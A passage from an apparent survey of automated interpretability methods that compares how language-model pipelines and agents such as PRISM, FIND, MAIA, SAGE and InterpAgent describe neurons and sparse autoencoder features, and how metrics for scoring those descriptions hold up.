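OpenAI's list of tokens and numbers is hard for people to read, and Lee and colleagues suspected that it was hard for language models too. The list also takes about four times as many tokens as the text itself. They tried four simpler formats. One marks the strongly activating tokens with square brackets. Another, called Summary, gives the plain text followed by a list of the strongly activating tokens, and it cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959.

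With GPT-3.5 as the describer, Summary raised the average simulation score on randomly chosen neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. Five of the researchers rated descriptions without knowing which prompt had produced them, and their average rating rose from 3.5 to 4.3 out of 5. With GPT-4, neither measure differed significantly. GPT-4 could evidently handle the awkward format, so the main benefit of Summary for a capable describer is its lower cost.

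Choi and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce, also marked the active tokens instead of listing numbers. They described all 458,752 feed-forward neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model that Meta released in 2024. Neurons in this model can have strongly negative or strongly positive activations, so they gave each neuron two descriptions. For example, one neuron had its highest activations on "east" and "west" in phrases such as "west coast", and its lowest on places in the Pacific Northwest.

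Their most effective change was to write many descriptions of each neuron and keep the one with the highest score. For one neuron, the exemplars included an English legal notice in capitals and passages in Russian and Italian. One candidate description, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", scored 0.01. Another, which listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86. A method that writes only one description could easily have returned the one that scored 0.01.

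Scoring dozens of descriptions per neuron with a large simulator would have been too expensive, so they fine-tuned a small model to predict activations directly. They also trained the describer by having GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, write 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, then fine-tuning it on the highest-scoring ones. The original model would have needed about 150 attempts to match the score the fine-tuned version reached with 50. For the full set of neurons, they took the best of 25 attempts. Asking the model to reason step by step lowered the scores, they think because it made the descriptions less varied.

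Choi and colleagues compared these descriptions with those of an expert annotator, one of the researchers, who described 100 random neurons from the same exemplars. The expert could check drafts against the simulator and revise them. On new text, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the expert's 0.55. The simulator had been trained on descriptions much like the automated ones, which could have raised their scores, so the researchers repeated the test with a larger model that had no such training. The averages fell to 0.38 for the automated descriptions and 0.34 for the expert's. The automated descriptions still scored slightly higher, but they were chosen from 25 attempts, while the expert made about three.

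Changing only the simulator lowered the score from 0.61 to 0.38, so the difference between 0.61 for Llama and 0.151 for GPT-2 XL does not show that descriptions became four times as good. Choi and colleagues also warn that a fine-tuned simulator may learn connections between wording and activations that people would not make, and so give higher scores to descriptions that are less useful to human readers.

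Researchers can also train a model to describe its own features. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) fine-tuned language models to describe what activates their internal features, and found that a model described its own features better than other models did, even when the others were more capable.

### Sparse autoencoder features

The same pipeline works for sparse autoencoder features, but there can be millions of them, and each is inactive on almost all text. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) adapted the pipeline to handle both problems in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They collected activations on 10 million tokens of web text. For each feature, they gave Llama 3.1 70B a set of 40 short excerpts with the active tokens marked.

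Their choice of excerpts involved a trade-off. Descriptions based only on the strongest activations were specific but often did not cover the feature's weaker responses. Sampling evenly across the range of activations sometimes gave descriptions too broad to mean much. Sampling at random from a wider set of examples covered more of the feature's behaviour, but sometimes covered its strongest responses less well.

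Paulo and colleagues found few or no activating examples for some features. In an autoencoder with 131,000 features per layer, trained on Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the features never activated on the 10 million tokens, and 30% activated no more than 200 times. When they used text closer to the training data, only 1% never activated, so a feature that looks dead may activate on different text.

They also replaced simulation with tests that need less computation. If a feature is nearly always at zero, knowing when it is active matters more than knowing how strongly. In detection scoring, a language model reads the description and an excerpt, then predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in the excerpt. This takes one short answer per excerpt instead of a prediction for every token. Another test, fuzzing, marks some tokens in the excerpt, and the model judges whether the feature is active on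 them. A description that names the right words but the wrong contexts can pass fuzzing and do worse on detection. Simulation is still used, and Transluce has released a simulator that predicts activations token by token for features of Llama-3.1-8B.

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, applied these tools to 540 features of a small Llama model, each active mainly in one of 15 languages. The median accuracy was 75% for detection and 76% for fuzzing, compared with 50% for guessing. Across both tests, the scoring model was usually right when it predicted that a feature was active (average precision 0.85), but it missed about a third of the cases where the feature was active (average recall 0.64), so the descriptions tended to be too narrow.

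Two of their descriptions also show how a describer can leave out what all its examples share. Both features are specific to English, but neither description mentions the language. One refers to conversational fragments, filler words and pronouns, and the other to numbers, dates and punctuation in formal writing. Presumably every excerpt was in English and the describer treated English as the default. Someone searching the descriptions for English-specific features would miss both.

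*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) gives this work to an agent that also tests and refines its descriptions.

### What descriptions cost

The published costs cover different amounts of work, but they show where the money goes.

| Study | Units described | Writing descriptions | Scoring them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 458,752 neurons | $15,951 (3.5 cents each) | $5,174 (1.1 cents each) |
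| Paulo and colleagues | 1 million features (estimate) | $200 (0.02 cents each) | not included |
| Andrylie and colleagues | 540 features | about $5 (0.9 cents each) | about $45 (8.3 cents each) |

Choi and colleagues spent 3.5 cents per neuron, which covered 25 attempts at each of its two descriptions. Scoring was cheap because their simulator was small. Andrylie and colleagues used GPT-4.1, a larger commercial model. They wrote one description per feature and tested it on 100 examples with each of two methods. At their rates, a million features would cost about $9,000 to describe and $83,000 to score. A team with a limited budget may describe every feature but score only a sample, which would leave most of the descriptions unchecked.

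### Several descriptions for one neuron

Better prompts and more attempts do not help much if no single description fits. Suppose a neuron's activation is 9 or 10 on text about court cases and 6 or 7 on recipes. The top five excerpts will all be about courts, so the description will be something like "legal proceedings". If the scoring excerpts also come mainly from the top of the range, the description will score well. An editor who removes the neuron to change how the model handles legal text may also make the model worse at recipes, which the description doesn't mention.

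Including weaker activations adds the recipes to the excerpts, but the describer may then generalize from courts and recipes to "formal or procedural language", which also covers a lot of text that doesn't activate the neuron. It could instead write "court cases or recipes", but it would have to separate the excerpts into two groups, and most prompts ask for one pattern.

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) sorts a neuron's excerpts by meaning before describing them. For each neuron, PRISM collects 1,000 excerpts whose average activation is in the top 1%. It uses another model to turn each excerpt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups the excerpts into five clusters. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro describes each cluster from its 20 most strongly activating excerpts. PRISM always produces five descriptions, so a neuron with a single meaning should get five similar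 ones. For example, nearly every description of one neuron included "units of time". PRISM uses the average similarity between the five descriptions to measure how polysemantic the neuron is.

To test a description, PRISM generates text that fits it and compares the neuron's activations on that text with its activations on control text. The score, called the AUC, is the probability that a fitting text activates the neuron more than a control text does, so 0.5 is chance. The rival descriptions came from OpenAI for GPT-2 XL and from a method called Output-Centric for the other models.

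| Units | PRISM, best of five | PRISM, average of five | Rival method, one description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | .85 | .65 | .64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | .71 | .52 | .55 |
| GPT-2 Small autoencoder features | .57 | .51 | .57 |
| Gemma 2 autoencoder features | .54 | .43 | .58 |

PRISM has an advantage in the GPT-2 XL comparison, where it scored .85 to OpenAI's .64, because it takes the best of five descriptions for each neuron and OpenAI's method gives only one. When the researchers ran a sanity check by giving neurons descriptions that belonged to other neurons, the best of five still scored .65. The gap between .65 and .85 is therefore better evidence that PRISM found something real than the comparison with OpenAI. On average, though, PRISM's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons were no better than OpenAI's, and for Llama the average was close to chance. Many of the five presumably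 describe text that happened to be in a cluster, not what activated the neuron.

PRISM did not help with autoencoder features. Its researchers interpret the low scores as a sign that neurons are easier to describe reliably than features. Another possible explanation is that PRISM picks 512-token excerpts by their average activation, which suits a neuron that responds throughout a passage better than a feature that responds to a few words.

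*NeuronScope* (January 2026) separates the descriptions instead of the texts. It splits its draft descriptions into single conditions, groups those with similar meanings, and keeps a representative from each group. GPT-4o then rewrites each representative for up to five rounds. In each round, it receives the earlier versions with their simulation scores and proposes eight new ones. The method keeps the highest-scoring version.

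The researchers tested this on three models, using 200 frequently active neurons from each of four layers per model. Rewriting raised the average score in every layer, by about 0.05 for Llama-3.1-8B (for example, from 0.453 to 0.508 in layer 5) and by 0.06 to 0.10 for Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Llama's neurons had about five descriptions each, compared with two or three in the other models.

These results support rewriting descriptions in response to scores, but they provide little evidence on whether splitting them helps, because the main comparison was with a version that used the same splits without the rewriting. The paper also compares some of its descriptions with ones from Choi and colleagues' method, but without scores. In one case, the older method had described a neuron as responding to the names of certain American cities, often university towns, such as Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla.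 NeuronScope replaced this with three descriptions: the word "Rolla", towns known for an institution or event, and the names of towns anywhere in the world. These overlap, and the last is far broader than the first. They look more like three attempts to describe one meaning than descriptions of three meanings, so the number of descriptions may overstate how polysemantic a neuron is.

With several descriptions per neuron, a search misses fewer neurons but returns more false leads. A search for "recipes" could now find the neuron that responds to both recipes and court cases. It could also return neurons that got the label from one loose cluster of excerpts, and the searcher would have to test each one to see whether it responds to recipes at all.

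## Agents that test their descriptions by experiment

An interpretability agent is a language model that tests its own descriptions of neurons by experiment. It proposes a description, chooses inputs to try, reads the activations and revises the description, repeating these steps until it accepts the description or reaches a limit. The agent uses each result to decide what to try next, whereas SASC tests finished descriptions on new text only to choose between them.

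The choice of inputs determines how much the agent can learn. Suppose a neuron responds to "car", and the agent is considering the descriptions "vehicles" and "road vehicles". Testing "boat" would help the agent choose between them, because only "vehicles" predicts a high activation. Both descriptions predict a high activation for "bus", so testing it would help little. Exemplars rarely include near misses like "boat".

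### Two experiments by GPT-4

Schwettmann and colleagues published the full record of GPT-4's work on the road-transport neuron. GPT-4 could run the neuron on any words it chose, and it tried 25 words in four rounds.

| Round | Words that activated the neuron | Words with activations near 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | car (0.98) | cat, dog, fish, tree, house |
| 2 | bicycle (0.41) | love, hate, happiness, sadness, airplane |
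| 3 | bus (0.98), train (0.13) | boat (0.0004), walking, running, swimming, lion, television |
| 4 | motorcycle (0.95), scooter (0.54) | helicopter, submarine, spaceship |

GPT-4 picked the words in round 1 more or less at random. Only "car" activated the neuron, so the topic could still have been machines, metal objects, city life or many other things. In round 2, "bicycle" suggested transport, while "airplane" counted against transport in general. GPT-4 then tried other ways of getting around, and the near-zero scores for "boat" and "walking" narrowed the topic to land vehicles. In round 4, it checked this with more vehicles for land, air, sea and space.

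GPT-4 then answered "ground transportation vehicles" without following up on the low score for "train". Testing "tram", "subway" and "locomotive" would probably have ruled out rail transport.

An agent can also run a good experiment and misread the results. Another function in the benchmark takes numbers:

*f*(*x*) = −4.5 tanh((2π/5.9)(*x* − 5.7)) + 5.2

The function stays close to 9.7 for low values of *x*, falls steeply around 5.7, and stays close to 0.7 after that. GPT-4 found that the value changed somewhere between −50 and 50, so it tested every whole number in that range. The function returned 8.05 at 5, 3.81 at 6 and 1.23 at 7. GPT-4 reported that the drop occurred between −6 and 0, even though it had measured 9.7 at 0. It had all the data it needed, so more tests might not have corrected the mistake.

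### What FIND measures

Both functions come from FIND, which contains over 2,000 functions whose rules the researchers know because they wrote them. About 1,000 take numbers and 1,000 take strings of letters. The others imitate parts of a language model. Of these, "entity" functions score words by how closely they relate to a topic, as the road-transport neuron does, and "relation" functions look up facts, such as a country's capital.

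The researchers made many functions harder to describe, in ways that resemble real networks. Some numerical functions add random noise to their output, and others return random values over one interval. Most of the string functions combine operations, such as reversing a word and then replacing a letter. Sixty entity functions respond to either of two unrelated topics, as polysemantic neurons do. Some relation functions work everywhere except in one subdomain. One, for example, gives the colour of every gemstone except red ones.

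A language model called Vicuna-13B runs the entity functions. It receives a word and must answer 1 if the word relates to the topic and 0 if it does not. The function returns

*s* = *p*₁ / (*p*₀ + *p*₁),

where *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the probabilities that Vicuna gives the two answers. If it gives 1 a probability of 0.6 and 0 a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75. To check that this works, the researchers had people list ten words for each of 140 topics. These words scored 0.85 on average, and words from other topics scored 0.08.

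For numerical and string functions, the agent also writes code, which the researchers run to see whether it gives the right outputs. They test each verbal description by giving it to another language model with three examples and asking which one comes from the function described. Guessing would give a score of about 0.33.

### Why choosing one's own inputs can hurt

The best agent, which used GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Its code was correct for 33% of the numerical functions and 23% of the string functions. Its verbal descriptions of string functions scored 0.82, but vague or slightly wrong answers are more likely to pass the verbal test.

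Schwettmann and colleagues also compared three ways of choosing the inputs for entity and relation functions. In the first, the interpreter chose all the inputs itself. In the second, it received a fixed set of exemplars and could not run experiments. In the third, it received the exemplars and could then experiment further.

| Interpreter and function type | Own inputs only | Exemplars only | Exemplars, then experiments |
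|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, entities | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4, relations | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| GPT-3.5, entities | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| GPT-3.5, relations | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

On entity functions, GPT-4 did much worse with inputs it chose itself than with a fixed set. The researchers attributed this to narrow search. Language models tend to start with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a function whose topic is arachnids or *The New York Times*. If every activation is close to zero, the agent also can't tell which inputs to try next.

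Suppose, as a rough illustration, that one common word in 20 relates to a broad topic and one in 200 to a narrow topic. An agent that tries 25 common words at random has a 72% chance of finding at least one related to the broad topic but only a 12% chance for the narrow topic. The exemplars remove this problem because two of the ten inputs in each set relate to the function. People chose those two from a list written for the benchmark. For a real neuron, researchers have to find activating inputs by running a large probing dataset through the model.

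Once GPT-4 had exemplars, further experiments did not raise its average score on entity functions, but they raised its score on relations from 0.74 to 0.92. This is the clearest evidence in FIND that experiments help, because the exemplars were the same in both conditions. One likely reason is that two good examples are often enough to identify a topic, while finding an exception to a rule takes more searching. Someone who sees "Germany → Berlin" can guess that a function returns capitals, but will learn that it fails for Asia only by trying an Asian country.

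Agents often missed such exceptions anyway. Rott Shaham, who co-led the FIND study, thinks the agents probably took too few samples in the irregular regions (Gordon, 2024, *AI agents help explain other AI systems*). Missing exceptions would matter in an audit, because auditors often look for the few inputs on which a model behaves differently.

Llama-2, a weaker model, often made up the function's output instead of running the function, and its scores for entity functions were at chance when it chose its own inputs. Its runs averaged 1.4 exchanges with the function, compared with 4.1 for GPT-4. A description presented as based on experiments therefore needs a log showing that they were run.

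### MAIA and experiments with images

FIND's agent could only type inputs. A year later, Rott Shaham and colleagues built MAIA, an agent that works on image models and can run more kinds of experiments. It uses GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, to write short Python programs that combine several tools.

MAIA often starts by retrieving a neuron's 15 exemplars. It can then generate new images from a written prompt with Stable Diffusion, or edit an existing image. This lets it separate things that usually appear together, using images that are rare in photograph collections. In one run it tested whether a neuron responded to a bow tie on a child as well as on a pet, and in another it added antelope horns to a horse.

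Another tool sends results to a new copy of GPT-4V, without any record of the earlier experiments, and prompts it to describe the highlighted regions or what several images have in common. Rott Shaham and colleagues added this to limit confirmation bias, since a model whose working description is already "bow ties" may report bow ties in ambiguous images. MAIA can also log results for use in later experiments.

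The researchers ran MAIA on 100 randomly chosen units in each of three vision models: ResNet-152, which classifies images; DINO, which was trained on unlabeled images; and the image half of CLIP. MILAN described the same units from their exemplars. Human experts described a quarter of the units, using MAIA's tools to run their own experiments.

To compare three descriptions of a unit, GPT-4 used each one to write prompts for seven images that should activate the unit and seven that should not, giving 42 prompts per unit. Another copy of GPT-4 then chose the seven prompts that fit each description best and the seven that fit it worst. The researchers generated the images and recorded the unit's activations. A good description should fit the images that activate the unit strongly and not the ones that don't.

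MAIA's descriptions did better than MILAN's on all three models, and often about as well as the experts'. But MILAN is a fairly weak baseline, because it is an older method that simpler ones have also beaten. MAIA may also have an advantage because it tests its drafts on generated images, which MILAN doesn't use. The test can only rank the descriptions it includes, and if none of them leads to a relevant prompt, the activations provide little information about any of them.

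### Neurons with known answers

Real neurons have no known correct descriptions to check against, so Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 synthetic neurons from software that finds and outlines objects named in a text prompt. Each synthetic neuron returns the software's confidence that its concept is in the image, and a copy of the image with the concept highlighted. Some respond to one concept, such as stripes. Others imitate polysemantic neurons by responding to either of two concepts. The most complex respond to a concept only when another is present, such as a dog when there is also a leash.

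Crowd workers saw the correct label for a neuron next to two descriptions and picked the description that matched the label better. They preferred MAIA to MILAN in 73% of trials, MAIA to the experts in 53%, and the experts to MILAN in 83%. The experts had described only a quarter of the neurons (about 21), so 53% is best treated as a tie. The synthetic neurons are also simpler than many real ones, because the software can detect only concepts that are easy to name and outline.

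The researchers then removed tools to see which ones mattered. On average, MAIA did worse with only the exemplars or only the image generator than with both, which agrees with the results from FIND. Replacing Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 3, a better image generator, improved the descriptions further, so the quality of the tools was limiting the agent's performance.

Faulty images can look like evidence against a correct description. If MAIA requests a picture without a bow tie and the editor leaves the bow tie in, the neuron will stay active and MAIA may conclude that bow ties don't matter. The editor handled replacements better than removals, so Rott Shaham and colleagues told MAIA to request replacements, such as a plain shirt in place of the bow tie, though some edits still failed.

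MAIA also continued to show confirmation bias and to draw conclusions from small samples, so the researchers say a person needs to supervise it. They add that when MAIA finds nothing, that is not evidence that nothing is there. These limits also apply when they use MAIA for larger tasks, such as looking for biases in a classifier or choosing neurons that do not depend on spurious features.

### Agents for sparse autoencoder features

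More recent agents apply the same approach to features of language models. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among four roles, all played by GPT-5. An explainer reads a feature's ten strongest exemplars and proposes several descriptions. A designer writes text to test each description, an analyser interprets the activations, and a reviewer assesses the evidence.

After each test, SAGE can accept a description, reject it, refine its wording, or keep it and test it on different text. The last option is for cases where the test may have been flawed rather than the description. When the loop ends, the reviewer combines all the accepted descriptions, so a polysemantic feature can have more than one description.

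The tests can correct descriptions that are too broad. One feature of the model Qwen3-4B already had the description "English negative contractions using 'n't'". SAGE tried "won't" and "don't", which did not activate the feature, and narrowed the description to "can't". Another feature responds to locks in computer code, which stop two parts of a program from changing the same data at once. SAGE tested the sentence "He turned the lock on the door", found no response, and added to the description that ordinary uses of "lock" don't activate the feature. A person searching for features about physical security could then skip it.

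Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia, a website that publishes machine-written descriptions of features. Both methods used GPT-5 and the same exemplars. For generative accuracy, a language model writes sentences from a description, and the score is the share of them that activate the feature at more than half the strength of its strongest exemplar. Predictive accuracy is a simulation score of the kind OpenAI introduced, measured on text the describer hasn't seen. The table shows the published scores averaged over four layers of each model.

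| Model | Generative accuracy, Neuronpedia | Generative accuracy, SAGE | Predictive accuracy, Neuronpedia | Predictive accuracy, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

SAGE roughly doubled generative accuracy but improved predictive accuracy much less. This is expected because SAGE accepts a description when text written from it activates the feature, which is almost the same test as generative accuracy. A narrow description can do well on that test and still miss many of the feature's other activations. The study covered only ten features per layer, so one unusual feature could noticeably change a layer's score.

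Some of SAGE's descriptions show that experiments can reveal patterns that would be hard to guess. SAGE describes one feature as responding to "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong", but not to "Amsterdam" or "hamster". The three words it responds to share a sequence of letters but no meaning, so a describer looking for a topic could easily miss the pattern.

### Finding the feature first

SAGE must be given a feature to study. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* presents InterpAgent, a system that also searches for features to study. One of its agents, FeatureFinder, records every feature's activation on each text in a labelled set, such as texts in several languages. It uses a statistical test to find features that are more active on one group of texts than on the others, discards those with small differences, and has a language model check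 the rest. For Romance languages, 2,453 features passed the statistical stage and 18 passed the final check.

With this method, the auditor starts with examples of the behaviour and looks for features that respond to them, whereas auditors usually describe every feature and then search the descriptions. A poor description can't make this search miss a feature, though the language model's final check could still discard a useful feature. The auditor also needs suitable examples, so the method can't find a problem that nobody has thought of.

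The researchers also ran FeatureFinder on the neurons of a small model trained to have very few non-zero weights. Other researchers had worked out by hand which four neurons the model used to close quotation marks in Python code. FeatureFinder found two of the four. It missed one that responds to both single and double quotes because it was looking for differences between the two kinds. The fourth worked on a quantity that FeatureFinder did not measure.

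The second agent, FeatureExplainer, starts from one or more descriptions of a feature. For each, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar texts that should not, then records the activations. It ranks the descriptions on seven measures, including detection and fuzzing, and averages the ranks. It then looks at where the best descriptions did poorly and writes new ones. If two descriptions with different meanings do about equally well, it reports both and flags the feature as polysemantic.

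A one-pass method described one feature as responding to expressions of knowledge and understanding about technology and troubleshooting, but FeatureExplainer found that the feature depended on informal French. The descriptions of the English-specific features left out the language in the same way. Contrasting texts are a good way to catch this omission. If a French text activates the feature and an English text on the same subject does not, the describer has to account for the language.

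Revision did not always help. For another feature, the two leading descriptions were "coding snippets and equations" and the original, "terms related to medical research and methodologies". Four rounds of revision produced longer descriptions involving pharmacology, geometry and Spanish word forms, but they all ranked below those two. The system flagged the feature as polysemantic.

The researchers compared a one-pass description of each feature with up to four revisions. One of the revisions ranked first for 83% of 60 features with Claude 4 Sonnet, 79% of 300 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 64% of 1,600 with GPT-4o-mini.

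These win rates are weaker evidence than they appear. If the original description and its four revisions were equally good and their scores varied independently, one of the revisions would rank first 80% of the time. The results for Claude and Gemini are close to that. With GPT-4o-mini, the original description won more often than any single revision. The researchers also report that improvements tend to appear in the first one or two rounds. This fits the figures for Gemini, but with the other two models the third and fourth revisions won more often than the first two.

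### Testing without revising

Some of the benefit of experiments may come simply from discarding bad descriptions. The method of Ji and colleagues generates images from each label and drops the label if the images fail to activate the neuron, but it doesn't rewrite any labels. For one neuron, it produced both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Only 26% of the images generated from the first label activated the neuron strongly, compared with 98% for the second, so the method could identify the first as a probable mistake.

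Without this filtering, the method's activation rate fell from 86% to 73%, still above CLIP-Dissect's 58%. Skipping neurons with no clear preference may also help, since the remaining neurons are easier to describe.

The classifier's final layer allows a more independent check because the class names are the correct labels for its neurons. When both methods used the same list of common words, Ji and colleagues' labels and CLIP-Dissect's were almost equally similar to the class names (0.455 and 0.446). The large lead in activation rate does not appear in this test, although final-layer neurons may be too easy to label for the test to distinguish good methods from very good ones.

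Generated images also become less reliable for unusual subjects. The activation rate was 75% for a network trained on satellite photographs, compared with 84% for a comparable network trained on ordinary scenes. The generated images looked quite different from real aerial views. An auditor of a medical or industrial model could have the same problem.

Neuroscientists have used a similar procedure on biological neurons. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) studied 438 neurons in V1, the first visual area of the monkey's cortex, and 205 in V4, a later area. They used a "digital twin", a neural network trained on recordings from the monkeys to predict each neuron's response to an image. They screened 1.2 million photographs with the twin to find the 15 that activated each neuron most and, for neurons that are normally active, the 15 that suppressed it most. Google's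 Gemini 3.0 Pro captioned these photographs and then wrote the descriptions from the captions.

To test a description, Lad and colleagues generated images from it and adjusted their position, size and rotation to get the strongest predicted response. For 96% of V4 neurons, the best image produced a response above the 95th percentile for natural photographs. As a control, they adjusted random images in the same way, and these reached that level for only 9% of neurons, which shows that the content of the descriptions mattered.

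In V1, descriptions of what activates a neuron worked equally well, but descriptions of what suppresses it succeeded for only 57% of neurons, compared with 24% for the control. This may be because precise angles and spacings are hard to put into words or to draw from a written prompt. The procedure did recover V1 neurons' well-known preference for edges at particular angles, without being told to look for it.

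Lad and colleagues wrote each description in one pass and did not revise it after the test. The monkeys never saw the generated images, so any error in the digital twin would affect both the descriptions and the scores. The test is also fairly lenient, since only the best image has to succeed. One neuron responded to eye-like shapes on any background colour, and the generated images captured the eyes but not the fact that background colour made no difference.

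### The cost of repeated experiments

The InterpAgent paper compares its full loop with a one-pass description on 26 features, using GPT-4o-mini. The one-pass description took one call to the model, 727 tokens and 7 seconds. The full loop took 13 calls, about 17,000 tokens and 176 seconds. The cost per feature rose from $0.0002 to $0.0061, which the paper reports as a 34-fold increase. With the more capable GPT-5.4, the paper estimates a cost of $0.12 per feature.

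SAGE uses more tokens, about 26,500 for each turn of its loop. Starting with more candidate descriptions raised its predictive accuracy only slightly, from 0.648 with five to 0.664 with ten and 0.667 with fifteen.

These costs are small for a few hundred features but add up for a whole model. At InterpAgent's rates, a million features would cost about $6,000 with GPT-4o-mini and $124,000 with GPT-5.4.

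A cheaper plan is to describe every feature in one pass, search the descriptions, and run an agent only on the features that the search returns. The agent would remove many false leads. For example, a search for "locks" might return features for both door locks and locks in code, and an agent could tell them apart for a few cents. Someone editing the model could also run an agent on a neuron before removing it, to check whether the neuron responds to something else that the model needs.

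However, the agent would never examine a feature that the search had missed. A search for "French" would not have returned the French feature, because its one-pass description mentioned only technology and troubleshooting. To find such features, an auditor would have to run the agent on a sample of the features that the search did not return, or search the activations directly with labelled examples, as FeatureFinder does.

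## Scoring a description against the neuron's activity

The choice of score can change which description method looks best. MILAN's descriptions matched human wording better than Network Dissection's did, but matched the neurons' activations less well. To find out which scores to trust, Oikarinen and colleagues put the evaluations from 19 studies into a common form and tested 18 metrics.

### Two lists and a metric

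In this framework, an evaluation compares two lists of numbers. One list, *a*ₖ, holds the activation of neuron *k* on each input in a dataset. The other, *c*ₜ, holds a value for how well each input fits the description *t*, usually 1 if it fits and 0 if it doesn't. The metric is the formula that turns the two lists into a score.

The values in *c*ₜ can come from several sources. Network Dissection took them from existing human labels on its images. Other researchers ask crowd workers whether each input fits the description, have a model judge it, or generate new inputs from the description and count those as fitting. OpenAI's simulation method uses the simulator's predicted activations. Whatever the source, Oikarinen and colleagues say the inputs should differ from those used to write the description. Otherwise, a description that fits its own exemplars and little else could score well.

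Many metrics need a yes or no for each activation, so researchers choose a cut-off, such as the top 5% of activations, and call the inputs above it active. Let *A* be the set of active inputs and *C* the set of inputs that fit the description. Then:

recall = P(concept given active) = |*A* ∩ *C*| / |*A*|

precision = P(active given concept) = |*A* ∩ *C*| / |*C*|

IoU = |*A* ∩ *C*| / |*A* ∪ *C*|

Low recall means the neuron responds to things the description leaves out. Low precision means many inputs fit the description but don't activate the neuron. Either problem lowers IoU, which Network Dissection applied to pixels, and the F1 score, 2|*A* ∩ *C*| / (|*A*| + |*C*|). The two scores always rank descriptions in the same order. Some papers swap the names "precision" and "recall" because they treat the neuron as a detector of the concept.

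Correlation doesn't need a cut-off. The formula is the one OpenAI used for its simulation scores, now applied to *a*ₖ and *c*ₜ.

Oikarinen and colleagues use an imaginary neuron that activates only on pets to show how the metrics differ. It activates on the first three of the dataset's six images, which show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The last column of the table applies the correlation formula to the same example.

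| Description | Images that fit | Recall | Precision | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| cat | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| pet | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | undefined |

"Animal" gets perfect recall because all three active images show animals. "Dog" gets perfect precision because both dogs activate the neuron. Only "pet" gets a perfect IoU. The correlation for "animal" is undefined because the description fits every image, so *c*ₜ never varies and the formula divides by zero.

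### Removing and adding labels

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two tests for any metric. Both start with a neuron and its correct description, or the best one available. The missing-labels test makes the description too narrow by changing a random half of the 1s in *c*ₜ to 0. The extra-labels test makes it too broad by changing randomly chosen 0s to 1s until the number of 1s doubles. A useful metric should give a lower score after either change.

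They ran the tests on real units from eight combinations of model and dataset, covering both images and text, and on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. They rescaled scores to run from 0 to 1 and counted a score as dropping if it fell by more than 0.001. A metric passed if its score dropped for over 90% of neurons, averaged across the settings, in both the real and the simulated versions of each test.

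The table shows the results for real units. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the neuron and the description agree. AUC is the probability that an active input fits the description better than an inactive one, with ties counting as half. Inverse AUC, which PRISM used, is the probability that an input that fits the description activates the neuron more than one that doesn't fit. Mean activation difference is the average activation on inputs that fit minus the average on inputs that don't. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the cut-off for "fits the description" changes.

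| Metric | Score dropped after removing labels | Score dropped after adding labels | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | no |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | no |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | no |
| Inverse AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% | no |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | no |
| Correlation, half the inputs from the top | 87.8% | 60.3% | no |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |
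| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | yes |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |

Of the 18 metrics, only the five marked "yes" clearly passed. Two others had mixed results. One of them, the formula that MILAN and CLIP-Dissect use to choose their labels, passed with some settings and failed with others.

The failure of recall matters most in practice, because judging exemplars is a common way to check descriptions. Raters who see only a neuron's strongest inputs and say how many fit the description are measuring recall. Adding labels can never lower recall, so this check favors vague descriptions such as "animals". Precision has the opposite problem, because removing labels at random leaves it unchanged on average. In the test, precision fell for only about half of the neurons.

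The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an older experiment in which Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) showed annotators sets of sentences that most strongly activated single coordinates of BERT's final layer. The annotators found a pattern in 80% of these sets, 82% of the sets for random directions, and only 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences. The patterns were therefore real, but finding one was not evidence that the coordinate had a special role. One coordinate even had three incompatible descriptions, each from a different collection of text.

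The random changes to the labels are artificial, so Oikarinen and colleagues also tried real categories. For an ImageNet classifier, they replaced a concept with the next broader category in a dictionary hierarchy, or with its largest subcategory. The same metrics did well. Passing these tests is still only a minimum requirement, and the averages include some weak results. On the final layer of a network trained to recognise places, removing labels lowered F1 and IoU for only 57% of neurons.

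### Why rare activation causes the failures

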